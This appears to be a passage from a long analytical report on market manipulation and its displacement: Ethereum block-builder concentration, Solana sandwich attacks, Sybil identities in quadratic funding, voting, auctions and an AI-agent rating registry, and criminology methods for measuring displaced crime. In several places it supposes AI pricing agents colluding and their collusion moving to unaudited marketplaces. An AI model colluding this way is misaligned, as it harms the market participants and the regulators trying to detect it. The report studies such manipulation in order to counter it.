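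Yang and colleagues, whose method gives only a lower bound, estimate that the median daily loss rose from 4.1% before 2024 to 21.2% that year. They trace much of the increase to exclusive deals. In one auction in October 2024, Titan had an order worth 55.5 ETH from Banana Gun, a trading bot that people use through the messaging app Telegram. The next-best bid was 0.028 ETH, so Titan won by bidding 2.8 ETH, which left 52.7 ETH for Titan and Banana Gun to share. Orders that Banana Gun appeared to send only to Titan accounted for about a third of validators' estimated losses in 2024.

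Yang and colleagues could not see the deals, so they inferred that an order was exclusive when rival builders bid much less than they could have afforded if they had received it. When they tested the method on four partnerships that earlier research had identified, it matched orders to the right builder 96% to 99% of the time.

Exclusive deals can also move from one builder to another. Greenfield Capital, a firm that invests in the industry, reports that most of Beaverbuild's partners switched to Titan after Beaverbuild joined BuilderNet. It estimates that Titan builds about half of all blocks but takes 80% to 85% of builders' total surplus. If so, BuilderNet, an attempt to build blocks more openly, helped its largest competitor.

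### Did the separation move the concentration?

The builder market is more concentrated now than mining was. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* gives validators a concentration score of 0.10 in the first month after the change, 19% lower than the miners' score, which was therefore about 0.12. The builders' score is 0.32, more than two and a half times the miners'. Control over the order of transactions has become more concentrated since the separation, even though control over which blocks count was initially less concentrated than before.

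Those figures can't show how concentrated validators would be today without the separation. Some concentration would probably have arisen anyway, because large validators could also have made deals for private orders. Even before 2022, traders could send transactions privately to large mining pools. But a validator with 20% of the deposits can propose only about 20% of the blocks, while a builder can compete for every block. The separation may therefore have produced more concentration among builders than there would have been among validators without it.

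Defenders of the separation argue that concentration matters less among builders than among validators. Builders do not vote on blocks, so a dominant builder cannot rewrite the record as a dominant group of validators could. Small validators can still earn a competitive income if at least two builders are about equally good. The 2023 auctions largely support this argument, since 92% were competitive and the top builders had similar abilities. The designers meant to move the specialised work to builders, so in the net-effect formula, w, the harm of concentration in its new place, would be well below 1.

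Yang and colleagues reply that the argument depends on validators getting most of the money. If builders keep a fifth of it, large validators have a reason to bypass the auction and make their own deals, which small ones can't do. That would bring back the problem the separation was meant to solve. But their "loss" compares the winning bid with what a builder could have paid, not with what the validator would have earned alone. In the Banana Gun auction, the validator received 2.8 ETH, although the next-best offer was a hundredth of that. If it had built the block itself, it would not have had Banana Gun's order. The separation can therefore leave small validators better off even when builders keep too much, and the danger is that the largest validators will then bypass the auction.

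Concentration among builders also makes it easier to exclude transactions, although the developers had hoped the separation would prevent censorship. Heimbach and colleagues found that transactions from addresses under US sanctions were about twice as likely to appear in blocks that validators built themselves as in blocks they bought through the auctions. Builders that excluded such transactions produced more than half of all blocks until July 2024, when Beaverbuild stopped excluding them.

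### Building the auction into Ethereum

The current auctions depend on relays that validators must trust. In October 2022, a relay called Manifold failed to check the payments that builders promised. One builder noticed and used false promises to get 184 blocks onto the blockchain, and the validators received nothing for them.

*EIP-7732*, a proposal by Monnot, d'Amato and colleagues, would put the separation into Ethereum's own rules. A builder would sign a commitment to a particular block and reveal its contents later, so validators would no longer need to rely on a relay. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that the change was running on the Sepolia test network in late November 2026. Developers had scheduled it for a second test network on 15 December but had not set a date for Ethereum itself.

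Yang and colleagues point out that removing relays would not stop traders from giving one builder exclusive access to their orders. The change could even make it harder for new builders to enter the market, because builders would have to lock up money as a guarantee. In *The case against EIP-7732 for Glamsterdam*, Sigma Prime, one of the teams that would have to write the software for the change, objects to imposing this requirement on a market that is already highly centralised.

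A builder may also do better by withholding its block if prices move between commitment and disclosure. *The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (2025) estimates that this would have paid in 0.66% of Titan's blocks and 0.75% of Beaverbuild's, compared with 3.22% for a builder that relied more heavily on price differences between exchanges. Small builders often depend on a single kind of order, so they may be less reliable under the new rules than large ones.

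A separate proposal would make it harder for builders to exclude valid transactions. Developers had planned it for the following upgrade, but at the same November meeting some wanted to drop it and focus on protection against quantum computers.

### Jito closes its queue

Private orders also protect traders, because sandwich attackers find many of their victims in Ethereum's public queue, but the protection is incomplete. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) searched three years of records up to June 2026 for attacks on trades that were supposed to be hidden from attackers. On Ethereum, they found 30,607 attacks by seven bots, which probably belonged to one operator and made a net profit of about $255,000. On Solana, a faster blockchain, they found 28 million attacks, which earned $345 million.

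Two of the researchers work for companies with an interest in the subject. Flashbots runs one of the private channels in the study, and Category Labs develops Monad, a rival blockchain on which the study found no attacks. The study's code is public, so others can check the counts.

Solana has no built-in public queue. Traders' software sends each transaction to the few validators that will propose the next blocks. Jito Labs, which makes software for Solana's validators, had added a queue that held transactions for up to 200 milliseconds, during which searchers could look at them. Validators could choose whether to use it.

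Jito closed the queue on 8 March 2024, after a surge in sandwich attacks. In a statement quoted in CoinDesk's *Solana Client Developer Jito Ends 'Mempool' Function* (2024), it said that its attempts to reject only the attacks had become a "cat-and-mouse game". It therefore shut off access for every searcher, including those not attacking anyone.

Helius, a company that sells Solana infrastructure, argued at the time in *Solana MEV* that copying the queue would be hard both technically and socially, because many validators supported the closure despite the income they would lose. Helius later reported in its *Solana MEV Report* that the closure had immediately reduced harmful practices but encouraged new private queues that lacked transparency and mainly benefited a select group. Jito's co-founder Lucas Bruder reviewed that report before publication.

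The stock-trading venues that replaced dark pools publish records, but the private queues publish nothing comparable, so researchers have to infer the queues' use from the attacks. Heimbach and colleagues divide the attacks into periods, each beginning with an intervention. In a "tight" attack, the attacker's two trades come immediately before and after the victim's in the same block. The last column gives the share of attacks in blocks from validators that had more than 1.5 times the attacks expected from their number of blocks.

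| Period | Attacks per day | Tight | Across several blocks | In blocks from high-attack validators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 – March 2024: Jito's queue open | 9,000 | 54% | 39% | 50% |
| March – June 2024: queue closed | 28,000 | 87% | 13% | 7% |
| June 2024 – February 2025: first sanctions | 46,000 | 84% | 15% | 16% |
| February – October 2025: second sanctions | 26,000 | 18% | 79% | 9% |
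| October 2025 – June 2026: third sanctions | 20,000 | 1% | 96% | 2% |

The average for the first period is a poor baseline because there were few attacks before October 2023. Attacks then increased quickly, peaking at about 125,000 a day just before Jito closed the queue. After the closure, there were three times as many attacks a day as the first-period average, but less than a quarter as many as at the peak. The sudden drop in March suggests that the closure stopped many attacks at first. But attacks then rose again, and most were still tight, which suggests that the attackers could see their victims' trades in advance. This fits Helius's account of private queues, though it doesn't identify who ran them.

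### Sanctions on validators

Validators on Solana propose more blocks if more people entrust deposits to them. The Solana Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network, had a programme that gave validators such deposits. In June 2024, it removed validators that it accused of helping sandwich attackers from the programme. Marinade, which spreads its customers' deposits across many validators, excluded others in February 2025. A similar pool run by Jito dropped more in October.

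The first round had no visible success. Over the next eight months, attacks averaged 46,000 a day, and the share in blocks from high-attack validators rose from 7% to 16%. Both figures fell after the later rounds, but attacks had been declining since around the start of 2025, so Marinade's decision in February can't account for the whole change. The daily counts also don't adjust for trading activity.

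Attackers also changed their method. Between the third and last periods in the table, tight attacks fell from about 39,000 a day to 200, while attacks spread over several blocks rose from about 7,000 to 19,000. If the sanctions caused both changes, the rise in spread-out attacks offset about a third of the fall in tight ones. Spread-out attacks do not need help from one particular validator, so removing validators does little to stop them. But other trades are more likely to come in between and spoil them.

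### From validators to trading apps

As attacks became less concentrated among validators, they became more concentrated among users of certain trading apps. When Jito closed its queue, Blockworks' *Jito Labs ends mempool functionality citing impact on Solana users* suggested that people who traded through Telegram bots might be among those who benefited. By the second quarter of 2025, users of the trading app Axiom made up 41% of victims, and their share stayed above 37% afterwards. They were 14 to 21 times as likely to be victims as their share of trades would predict.

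About half of this excess disappears when Heimbach and colleagues exclude attacks with several victims, some of whom may have been caught by accident. The rest could come from information leaked by the apps or by the services that transmit their orders. It could also come from the apps' users trading many obscure tokens, which are more profitable to attack because their prices move a lot with each trade. The data can't separate these explanations.

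In April 2025, Jito introduced a protection that lets apps mark a trade so that nobody can place another trade ahead of it within the same package of transactions sent through Jito's system. Axiom had marked 98.5% of the trades that attackers later sandwiched. Only 16.5% of the attacks on those marked trades included a payment to Jito, so most of them probably reached validators by a route the protection did not cover.

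## Rewarding many separate participants, and the false identities that follow

The seven bots that attacked hidden trades on Ethereum probably belonged to one operator. Researchers had to infer this because anyone can open any number of blockchain accounts. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur explained that it is hard to stop one party from posing as many, because a computer on a network can identify other participants only by their messages, and one party can send messages under many names.

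A system could test each identity, for example by making it solve a puzzle that occupies an ordinary computer for a minute. But a party with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass for ten participants, and if the tests happen at different times, it can reuse the same computer for any number of names. Accepted identities could instead vouch for new ones, but a party with enough false identities can use them to vouch for more. Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority to certify identities, a system can rule out false ones only under unrealistic assumptions. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2009), in *Manipulating Scrip Systems*, give a credit card as an example of the real-world link that is needed.

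### Two rules that reward splitting

Quadratic funding is a way of subsidising projects such as open-source software. It favours projects with many small donors over those with a few rich ones. If a project receives donations c₁, c₂ and so on, its total funding is

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If one donor gives $100, the project receives (√100)², or $100, with no subsidy. If the same donor gives $10 under each of ten names, the project receives (10 × √10)², or $1,000, of which $900 is subsidy. A donor who owns the project can keep that subsidy.

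According to *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025), the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin has used this formula to share out a fixed pool, usually between $50,000 and $200,000. Gitcoin scales the subsidies to fit the pool, so false donors take money from other projects. If a project with ten real donors giving $10 each shares a $1,000 pool with the fake one, each project gets $500.

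An auction can reward a bidder for splitting into several identities even if no rule refers to the number of bidders. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction sells several items at once and accepts bids for combinations of them. It chooses the set of bids with the highest total, and each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value the other bidders receive. A bidder with only one name does best by bidding its true values.

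Suppose A bids $8 for two items together, and B values the pair at $6. If B bids under one name, A wins and pays $6, the value B would otherwise have received. If B instead enters as two bidders, each offering $7 for one item, their combined $14 wins. Each name pays the value that the other bidders lose because it took part, judged by the bids. They would get $8 without it and get $7 with it, so each name pays $1. B gets both items for $2, the seller's revenue falls from $6 to $2, and the items go to the bidder who values them less.

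Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara showed that bidders can profit in this way in *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (2004). This is risky for B, because it has offered far more than the items are worth to it. If A had bid $12, each of B's names would have paid $5, or $10 in total. DISH's two companies needed a small-business discount to profit from bidding separately, but here the payment rule is enough to make it profitable.

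### When a fee per identity is enough

The simplest remedy is to charge for each identity. Whether that works depends on how much an extra identity is worth.

Kash and colleagues modelled scrip systems, networks whose members earn tokens by doing jobs for each other and spend them to have jobs done. A member with false identities is more likely to be chosen for a job. Suppose a member stops seeking work once it has five tokens, and gets half as many chances to earn a token as to spend one. By their formula, it can pay for 49% of the jobs it wants done. One false identity raises this to 83%, a second to 95% and a third to 98%. The gains shrink quickly, so a moderate fee may stop most members from creating many identities. But as more members create them, less work remains for everyone else, who then have more reason to do the same. Kash and colleagues therefore advise designers to discourage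 false identities early.

In quadratic funding, each extra identity is worth more than the one before. If ten names give $10 each, an eleventh giving the same amount raises the project's funding from $1,000 to $1,210. Suppose the platform charges $50 per identity. A cheat with five names would lose $50, but one with twenty would make $2,800, unless the pool was too small to cover the full subsidy. An honest person giving $10 would pay $60 in total.

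The same problem affects voting in organisations run by the holders of a cryptocurrency token. Usually each token carries one vote, so splitting gains nothing. To reduce the power of large holders, some designers propose giving each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, work out what happens if each account costs c tokens to set up and use. The best strategy for someone with a tokens is to open a/(2c) accounts, which gives them

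a / (2√c)

votes. Their votes are therefore proportional to their wealth, which is what the square root was meant to prevent. Someone with 10,000 tokens in one account would have about 100 votes. If accounts cost one token each, the same person could have 5,000 votes. At 100 tokens each, they could still have 500, but someone who owned only 100 tokens could no longer vote at all.

Bennett and colleagues replayed past votes to estimate the cost of such an attack. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange whose token holders vote on its rules, they estimate that under square-root voting, an attacker could capture a $300 million vote for about $75,000. This figure comes from a calculation rather than an observed attack, and it assumes the attacker wants only voting power.

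A deposit that rose with each additional account could make splitting unprofitable. But to charge it, the organisation would have to know which accounts had the same owner.

### Discounting donors who act alike

Gitcoin has tried to check who its donors are. Its Passport system asked users to submit at least one social media account and pay some tokens, according to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024). The paper warns that people can still collude even if each has only one address.

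In an example based on *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020), two real people each have a project and $100 to give. Each donates $50 to their own project and $50 to the other's. Each project then receives (2 × √50)², or $200, so both people double their money without using a false name. Either can cheat by giving nothing to the other's project, in which case the other person gets back only $50 of their $100.

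In late 2023, Gitcoin introduced Connection-Oriented Quadratic Funding, a rule designed by Miller and colleagues that gives less weight to donors who support the same projects. Gitcoin treats everyone who donated to a project as a group. To set a project's subsidy, it takes every pair of groups and counts what the project received from donors in one group but not the other. It weights each donor's contribution by the share of their donations that went to the group's project. It then multiplies the two groups' weighted totals, takes the square root and adds the results for all pairs.

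The table applies this formula to ten false donors who each give $10 to the same project. Gitcoin would scale the figures to fit the pool, so only their relative sizes matter.

| What else each false donor gives | Extra spending | Subsidy before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 0 |
| $10 to a second project, the same for all | $100 | 0 |
| $10 to one of two other projects, with five donors each | $100 | 50 |
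| $1 to a different project each | $10 | 82 |
| $10 to a different project each | $100 | 450 |

False donors who all behave alike earn no subsidy. Their owner can regain some of it by making them appear to have different interests, which is a form of tactical displacement. This costs the owner money because the extra donations go to other people's projects, unless the owner controls those projects too.

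Ten real people who supported only one project would also earn it nothing, so the rule disadvantages a new project that brings its own supporters to the platform. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteer funding managers. One complained that people who independently recognise the same good projects "start getting penalized", and half of the managers worried that the rule gave people less reason to take part.

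All eight still thought the rule distributed money better than the original formula, and one said it had reduced the effects of fraud. Managers used it, alone or blended with the old formula, in 32 of the 38 rounds after its introduction, which is evidence that they liked it. Miller and colleagues did not count false identities before and after the change, so their study cannot show how many cheats gave up and how many diversified their donations.

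### Who rates the AI agents?

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents on a blockchain, with ratings that other agents can check before doing business with them. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied its use on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base until 13 May. By then, the three blockchains had more than 173,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings.

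The registry stops an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, but they can still rate it from a new account. Submitting a rating typically cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

A new account usually needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues looked up which account had first funded each reviewer, then which had first funded that account, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding traced back to the same source, even if they were on different blockchains.

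| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings, where an agent had others | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

The abstract says that the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior", but a shared source of funds doesn't prove that. Unrelated customers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange could look like one group. The study excludes smart contracts as funders but does not describe excluding exchanges or checking the method against known cases. A company that openly rated agents from several accounts would also be flagged.

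The reviewers' behaviour makes coordination more plausible in some cases. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote about three quarters of all ratings, and most of these ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and all but one of the accounts then did nothing more. The 80 accounts received their first money through a smart contract, so the main method would probably have missed them. The reported percentages may therefore be too high in some respects and too low in others.

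Although the ratings are labelled "Sybil", their purpose is also not entirely clear. On Ethereum, they mostly raised agents' scores, particularly for agents offering a working service. On the other two blockchains, they lowered scores or barely changed them. Many of the flagged ratings on Base went to agents that had not published a description, which suggests that a program was working through the list of agents.

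A manipulator does not yet need many identities, because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating and averages them all. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

Xiong and colleagues recommend capping ratings, limiting each reviewer's influence and giving more weight to scores from many distinct reviewers with evidence of a real transaction. These changes are sensible, but they would make extra identities more useful. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. If each account could rate an agent only once, that reviewer would need 1,181 accounts to post as many ratings, though the ratings themselves would still cost only about $3 in total. They therefore also propose treating accounts with the same funder as one. Manipulators could respond by funding their accounts from different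 places.

Requiring evidence of a transaction would help only if the registry checked it. Reviewers can now claim a payment without proving it. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with such a claim came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without one. Even verified payments could mislead, since someone who pays their own agent gets the money back.

The study does not show that anyone lost money because of these ratings. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could identify, the median agent had received $0.70. The incentive to manipulate ratings will grow if agents start handling larger sums.

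### Limiting losses through trust links

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that limits how much false identities can steal, however many there are. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to agents it knows. It can pay a stranger only through a chain of these trust links, each with enough unused trust to cover the payment. The payment ties up that amount of trust on every link until the buyer reports on the service. A good report frees the trust for other payments, and a bad one removes it permanently.

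Suppose honest agents have extended only two links, worth $10 each, to an attacker's identities. Every payment to the attacker has to cross one of these links, so honest agents can lose at most $20. The attacker can create 10,000 identities that trust each other with $1,000 apiece without raising this limit. Zhang and colleagues found that the limit held in tests with up to 10,000 false identities, using both a network based on Ethereum transactions and artificial data.

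An attacker could instead pose as a buyer and leave bad reports to use up the trust between honest agents. To do this, it first has to pay honest sellers and leave good reports. If chains can have at most four links, each dollar it pays can destroy no more than three dollars of that trust.

The system starts from a set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest, so Douceur's result still applies to it. A new seller pays one of these agents a fee to get its first link, which gives them considerable power over who can enter the market. An attacker may still be able to earn trust by behaving well for a while, then cheat up to the limit.

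### What the remedies cost and where cheating may go

| Remedy | Cost to newcomers | Cost to privacy | Where manipulation may move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees and deposits | Highest for people with little money | Low | To richer manipulators |
| Verified identity | Excludes people without the accepted accounts or documents | High, if the verifier can link people to their activity | To borrowed, rented or stolen identities |
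| Limits based on trust links | They need an introduction or must pay for one | Others may see who trusts whom | To agents that have earned or bought trust |
| Discounts for acting alike | New groups with shared interests count for less | The system must record what each person supports | To identities that imitate independent people |

Renting real people's identities could be profitable under the quadratic funding formula. Someone who supplies $100 for ten real people to donate can get $1,000 for their project, so they could pay each person up to $90 for the use of their name without losing money. Verification would confirm that all ten were different people. These studies do not measure how often people rent out their identities, so it is unclear how much of the manipulation verification would stop and how much would move to rented identities.

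Manipulators may also be able to buy a good reputation. Under ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and its ratings are attached to the agent, so a buyer could acquire the ratings along with the identity. If a registry erased an agent's ratings whenever the agent was transferred, people who bought a legitimate business would lose its record too.

Even perfect identity checks would not guarantee diversity, since agents with different owners may still run on similar models.

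The available remedies also depend on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents that one organisation controls, agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation that controls every agent can issue the identities itself, which removes Douceur's problem. A group of organisations can agree on a shared register. Nobody can impose one on the open internet, and Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

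### When collusion benefits everyone

An authority that finds a coalition or false identities still has to determine whether they do harm. In the scrip systems that Kash and colleagues modelled, collusion usually benefits everyone.

Someone who runs out of tokens can't have a job done until they earn more. If several people pool their tokens, each can ask for help as long as the group has any left. The group can also keep a smaller reserve than its members would need separately, so its members work less often for other people. This leaves more paid work for outsiders, who then run out of tokens less often. Breaking up the group would make its members and the outsiders worse off, even if none of the collusion moved elsewhere.

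This result depends on fixed prices and on members taking only jobs they can do themselves. If members could pass jobs to each other, they would act as false identities for one another and take work from outsiders. If they could set their own prices, a group that controlled a scarce resource could form a cartel.

False identities sometimes help in the model too. When only a few members have them, those members rarely run out of tokens and can keep paying others for work. But false identities can also cause a collapse, because members stop working when tokens are too easy to get. In one example, a system with 9.5 tokens per member worked almost perfectly until a fifth of the members each created one false identity, after which nobody would work. The designer could usually get the same benefits more safely by adjusting the supply of tokens.

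A designer could provide many of the benefits of collusion by letting members borrow tokens. The system would then need to stop them from escaping their debts by coming back under a new name.

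## Measuring displacement after an intervention

When Gitcoin changed its funding formula in 2023 to reduce the influence of false donors, nobody counted the false donors before and after. Even a count would have shown little about the change's effect, because some of them could have moved to another platform and others could have stayed and become harder to recognise. To measure an intervention's effect, an authority has to decide where else to look, what to compare the results with and how long to keep watching. Criminologists have worked on these problems for decades because police face them whenever they send extra officers to a particular street.

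### Why simple comparisons mislead

Suppose a regulator starts auditing marketplace A, where pricing agents make 100 collusive deals a month, and the number falls to 70. The regulator can't attribute the whole drop to the audits, since collusion might have declined anyway, for instance because a new competitor entered. The drop also doesn't show whether any of the 30 missing deals moved elsewhere.

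A comparison group helps with the first problem. Marketplace B also had 100 collusive deals a month, and nobody audits it. If B stays at 100, the regulator can reasonably conclude that the audits prevented 30 deals. But suppose 20 of those 30 deals moved to B, raising its total to 120. The usual method subtracts B's change from A's, so the audits appear more successful as more collusion moves to B. Here the result is −30 − 20 = −50, and the regulator would report 50 fewer deals when the total for both marketplaces has fallen by only 10.

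Statisticians call this interference, which means that treating one unit (a street, marketplace, person or agent) changes the outcome for another. Interference can also make a successful intervention look less effective than it was. If agents in B fear being audited next and their deals fall to 90, the subtraction gives a fall of 20, although the two marketplaces together have 40 fewer deals. The studies of Europe's dark-trading ban may have a similar problem, because they used unsuspended stocks for comparison and the new auctions attracted trading in those stocks too.

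Guerette therefore recommends measuring three areas: the target, a place where displaced crime would plausibly go, and a control area that resembles the target but is unaffected by the intervention or its side effects. The likely destination is often next door, but it can also be another park or an established prostitution market across town. The size of the destination area affects how easily displacement can be detected. Fifteen extra crimes are a rise of 30% in an area that normally has 50, but only 1% in an area with 1,500, where ordinary variation would hide them.

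### The displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, combined the three areas in a single number, the weighted displacement quotient. Let A be the number of crimes in the target area, B the number in the surrounding area and C the number in the control area, with 0 for before the intervention and 1 for after. Then

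quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The numerator is the change in the ratio of the surrounding area's crime to the control area's total, and the denominator is the same change for the target area. Dividing by the control total removes any trend that affects all three areas equally.

Suppose crime in the target falls from 100 to 60, crime in the surrounding area rises from 50 to 65, and crime in the control stays at 1,000. The numerator is 0.065 − 0.050 = 0.015 and the denominator is 0.060 − 0.100 = −0.040. The quotient is −0.375, so displacement cancels 37.5% of the reduction in the target. The table shows the quotient for other final crime counts in the surrounding area.

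| Surrounding area, after | Quotient | Change in target and surrounding area together | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1.125 | −85 | Benefits spread, and exceed the gain at the target |
| 30 | +0.5 | −60 | Benefits spread, and equal half the gain |
| 50 | 0 | −40 | No change in the surrounding area |
| 65 | −0.375 | −25 | Displacement cancels part of the gain |
| 90 | −1 | 0 | Displacement cancels all of it |
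| 110 | −1.5 | +20 | Displacement exceeds the gain |

These readings apply only if the target improved relative to the control, so an analyst should check the quotient's denominator first. If crime rises by 10 in both the target and the surrounding area, the quotient is +1, which looks like a spread of benefits although both places got worse. The quotient is also a proportion, so −0.375 could mean that 15 crimes moved or 1,500. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* adds a second measure, the total net effect, which is the net number of crimes prevented across both areas compared with what the control's trend would predict. In the original example, that is 40 − 15 = 25. Both measures treat a displaced crime as equal to one at the target, so an authority still has to apply the weight w from the net-effect formula.

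Bowers and Johnson caution that the result depends on the choice of control. If the control in the example had fallen from 1,000 to 800, a similar decline would have brought the target to 80 and the surrounding area to 40 without any intervention. The target would then have only 20 fewer crimes than expected, and the surrounding area would have 25 more. The quotient would be −1.25, which changes the result from a partial success to a failure even though crime in the two areas is the same as in the original example.

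Interference can reverse the quotient's sign. Suppose the control has only 100 crimes, and the 15 displaced crimes go there instead of to the surrounding area, which stays at 50. The control rises to 115, so the surrounding area appears to have improved by comparison. The quotient is about +0.14, and the analyst would report a spread of benefits even though more than a third of the gain was displaced crime.

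Small counts also make displacement hard to detect, because crime varies from month to month by chance. If crimes occur independently, a change from 50 to 65 has a margin of error of about 21, so the rise of 15 could easily be chance. The fall of 40 at the target has a margin of about 25 and is probably real. The surrounding area would need roughly 22 extra crimes before the analyst could tell displacement from chance, and that many would cancel more than half the reduction at the target. If an evaluation this small finds no significant displacement, the intervention may still have caused a good deal of it.

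In *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, Cahill (2011) applied the measure to five run-down housing sites that the authorities in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C., were rebuilding. She looked for displaced crime in two rings around each site, one extending to 1,000 feet and the other from 1,000 to 2,000 feet. In Washington, the quotients consistently suggested that benefits had spread to the surrounding area, while the Milwaukee results were mixed and included some displacement. But the Washington housing authority had relocated the residents across the city, and Cahill could not get their new addresses. If any crime moved with them, it would have occurred outside both rings.

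### How often policing displaces crime

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. Many checked for more than one type of displacement, which gave about 570 checks. Displacement appeared in 26% of those checks and a diffusion of benefits in 27%.

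| Type | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare spatial displacement with the gain from the intervention, and on average the displacement was smaller. These results are good evidence that crime does not always move, but weaker evidence about how much of it moves, because the percentages count checks rather than crimes. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* explains that the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Nearly half the checks were for movement to another place, and fewer than a tenth were for a change of method, which agents might try first when they lose a channel.

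Most evaluators had also designed their studies to find an effect at the target and looked for displacement as an afterthought. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010), in *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, describe what they believe was the first study mainly about displacement. They chose two small areas of Jersey City, New Jersey, one with street prostitution and one with drug dealing and violence. Around each, they marked an adjoining area and a second area beyond it. They wanted enough crime in these surrounding areas for a fall to be visible, but not so much that it would mask a rise.

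Police concentrated on two target areas, one for prostitution and one for drug activity, and had to justify any arrest they made in the surrounding areas. Observers made more than 6,000 visits of 20 minutes each to individual blocks and recorded what they saw. In the first month, visible prostitution fell by almost 70% in its target area, and visible drug activity fell by 55% in the other. Neither moved into the surrounding areas. Prostitution there was 38% to 64% lower than before, after adjustment for citywide trends. Drug activity there also fell, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

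Interviews helped explain why people stayed. Sex workers preferred streets where they knew someone who could help them, and drug dealers expected violence if they entered another dealer's territory. Only three sex workers and six people arrested at the drug site reported moving. This may be an undercount, because the researchers interviewed people arrested in the target areas, and anyone who had already left was less likely to be among them.

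Some sex workers had changed their methods, arranging meetings with clients instead of waiting on the street, where the observers would have counted them. Part of the recorded fall was therefore tactical displacement, and the same could be true in the surrounding areas. Weisburd and colleagues consider this displacement a possible benefit to the public because it reduces disorder on the street. Their study covered only two sites and had no comparison sites, so they used calls to the police to estimate citywide trends.

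*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports less encouraging results from a much larger experiment in Bogotá, Colombia. Working with the researchers, the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. The direct effects were modest, and in most cases crime appeared to move to neighbouring streets. Property crime seemed to move most easily, while violent crime may not have moved at all. In a 2019 draft, Blattman and colleagues ruled out a total reduction in crime of more than 2–3%, but found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5% across the city.

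The experiment included so many streets that some untreated ones were bound to be near treated ones. The patrols could therefore affect untreated streets too, and this interference would have biased a simple comparison. Researchers can measure the effect by comparing untreated streets close to the extra patrols with those further away. Blattman and colleagues used randomisation inference to judge whether a difference was due to chance. In this method, a computer repeats the random assignment many times, and the researchers count how often a difference at least as large as the real one appears when the patrols are assumed to have no effect.

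Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a lasting motive, such as theft for money, are more likely to move than crimes of passion. If they are right, an average across all kinds of crime is a poor guide to displacement among AI agents. An agent that earns a reward for colluding has a lasting motive, and it faces no rival gang when it enters a new marketplace. Its coordination may therefore move more easily than street crime.

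### Varying the share treated

Another way to detect interference is to treat different proportions of the units in different markets. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) did this in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, which studied a French programme that helped young, educated job seekers find work. They suspected that the people it helped might simply be taking jobs from others.

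The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a proportion of job seekers to help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose who would receive the help within each market.

To see why the first step matters, suppose every market has 100 job seekers and 40 jobs. Help makes a person twice as likely to get a job as someone without it, but creates no new jobs.

| Job seekers helped | Helped people who find a job | Others who find a job | Jobs filled |
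|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40% | 40 |
| 25 | 64% | 32% | 40 |
| 50 | 53% | 27% | 40 |
| 75 | 46% | 23% | 40 |
| 100 | 40% | – | 40 |

A researcher who studied any one market where only some people received help would conclude that the programme doubled people's chances. Comparing the people in that market who received no help with people in a market where nobody did would show that the first group's chances had fallen. Comparing whole markets would show that the programme did not improve people's chances overall.

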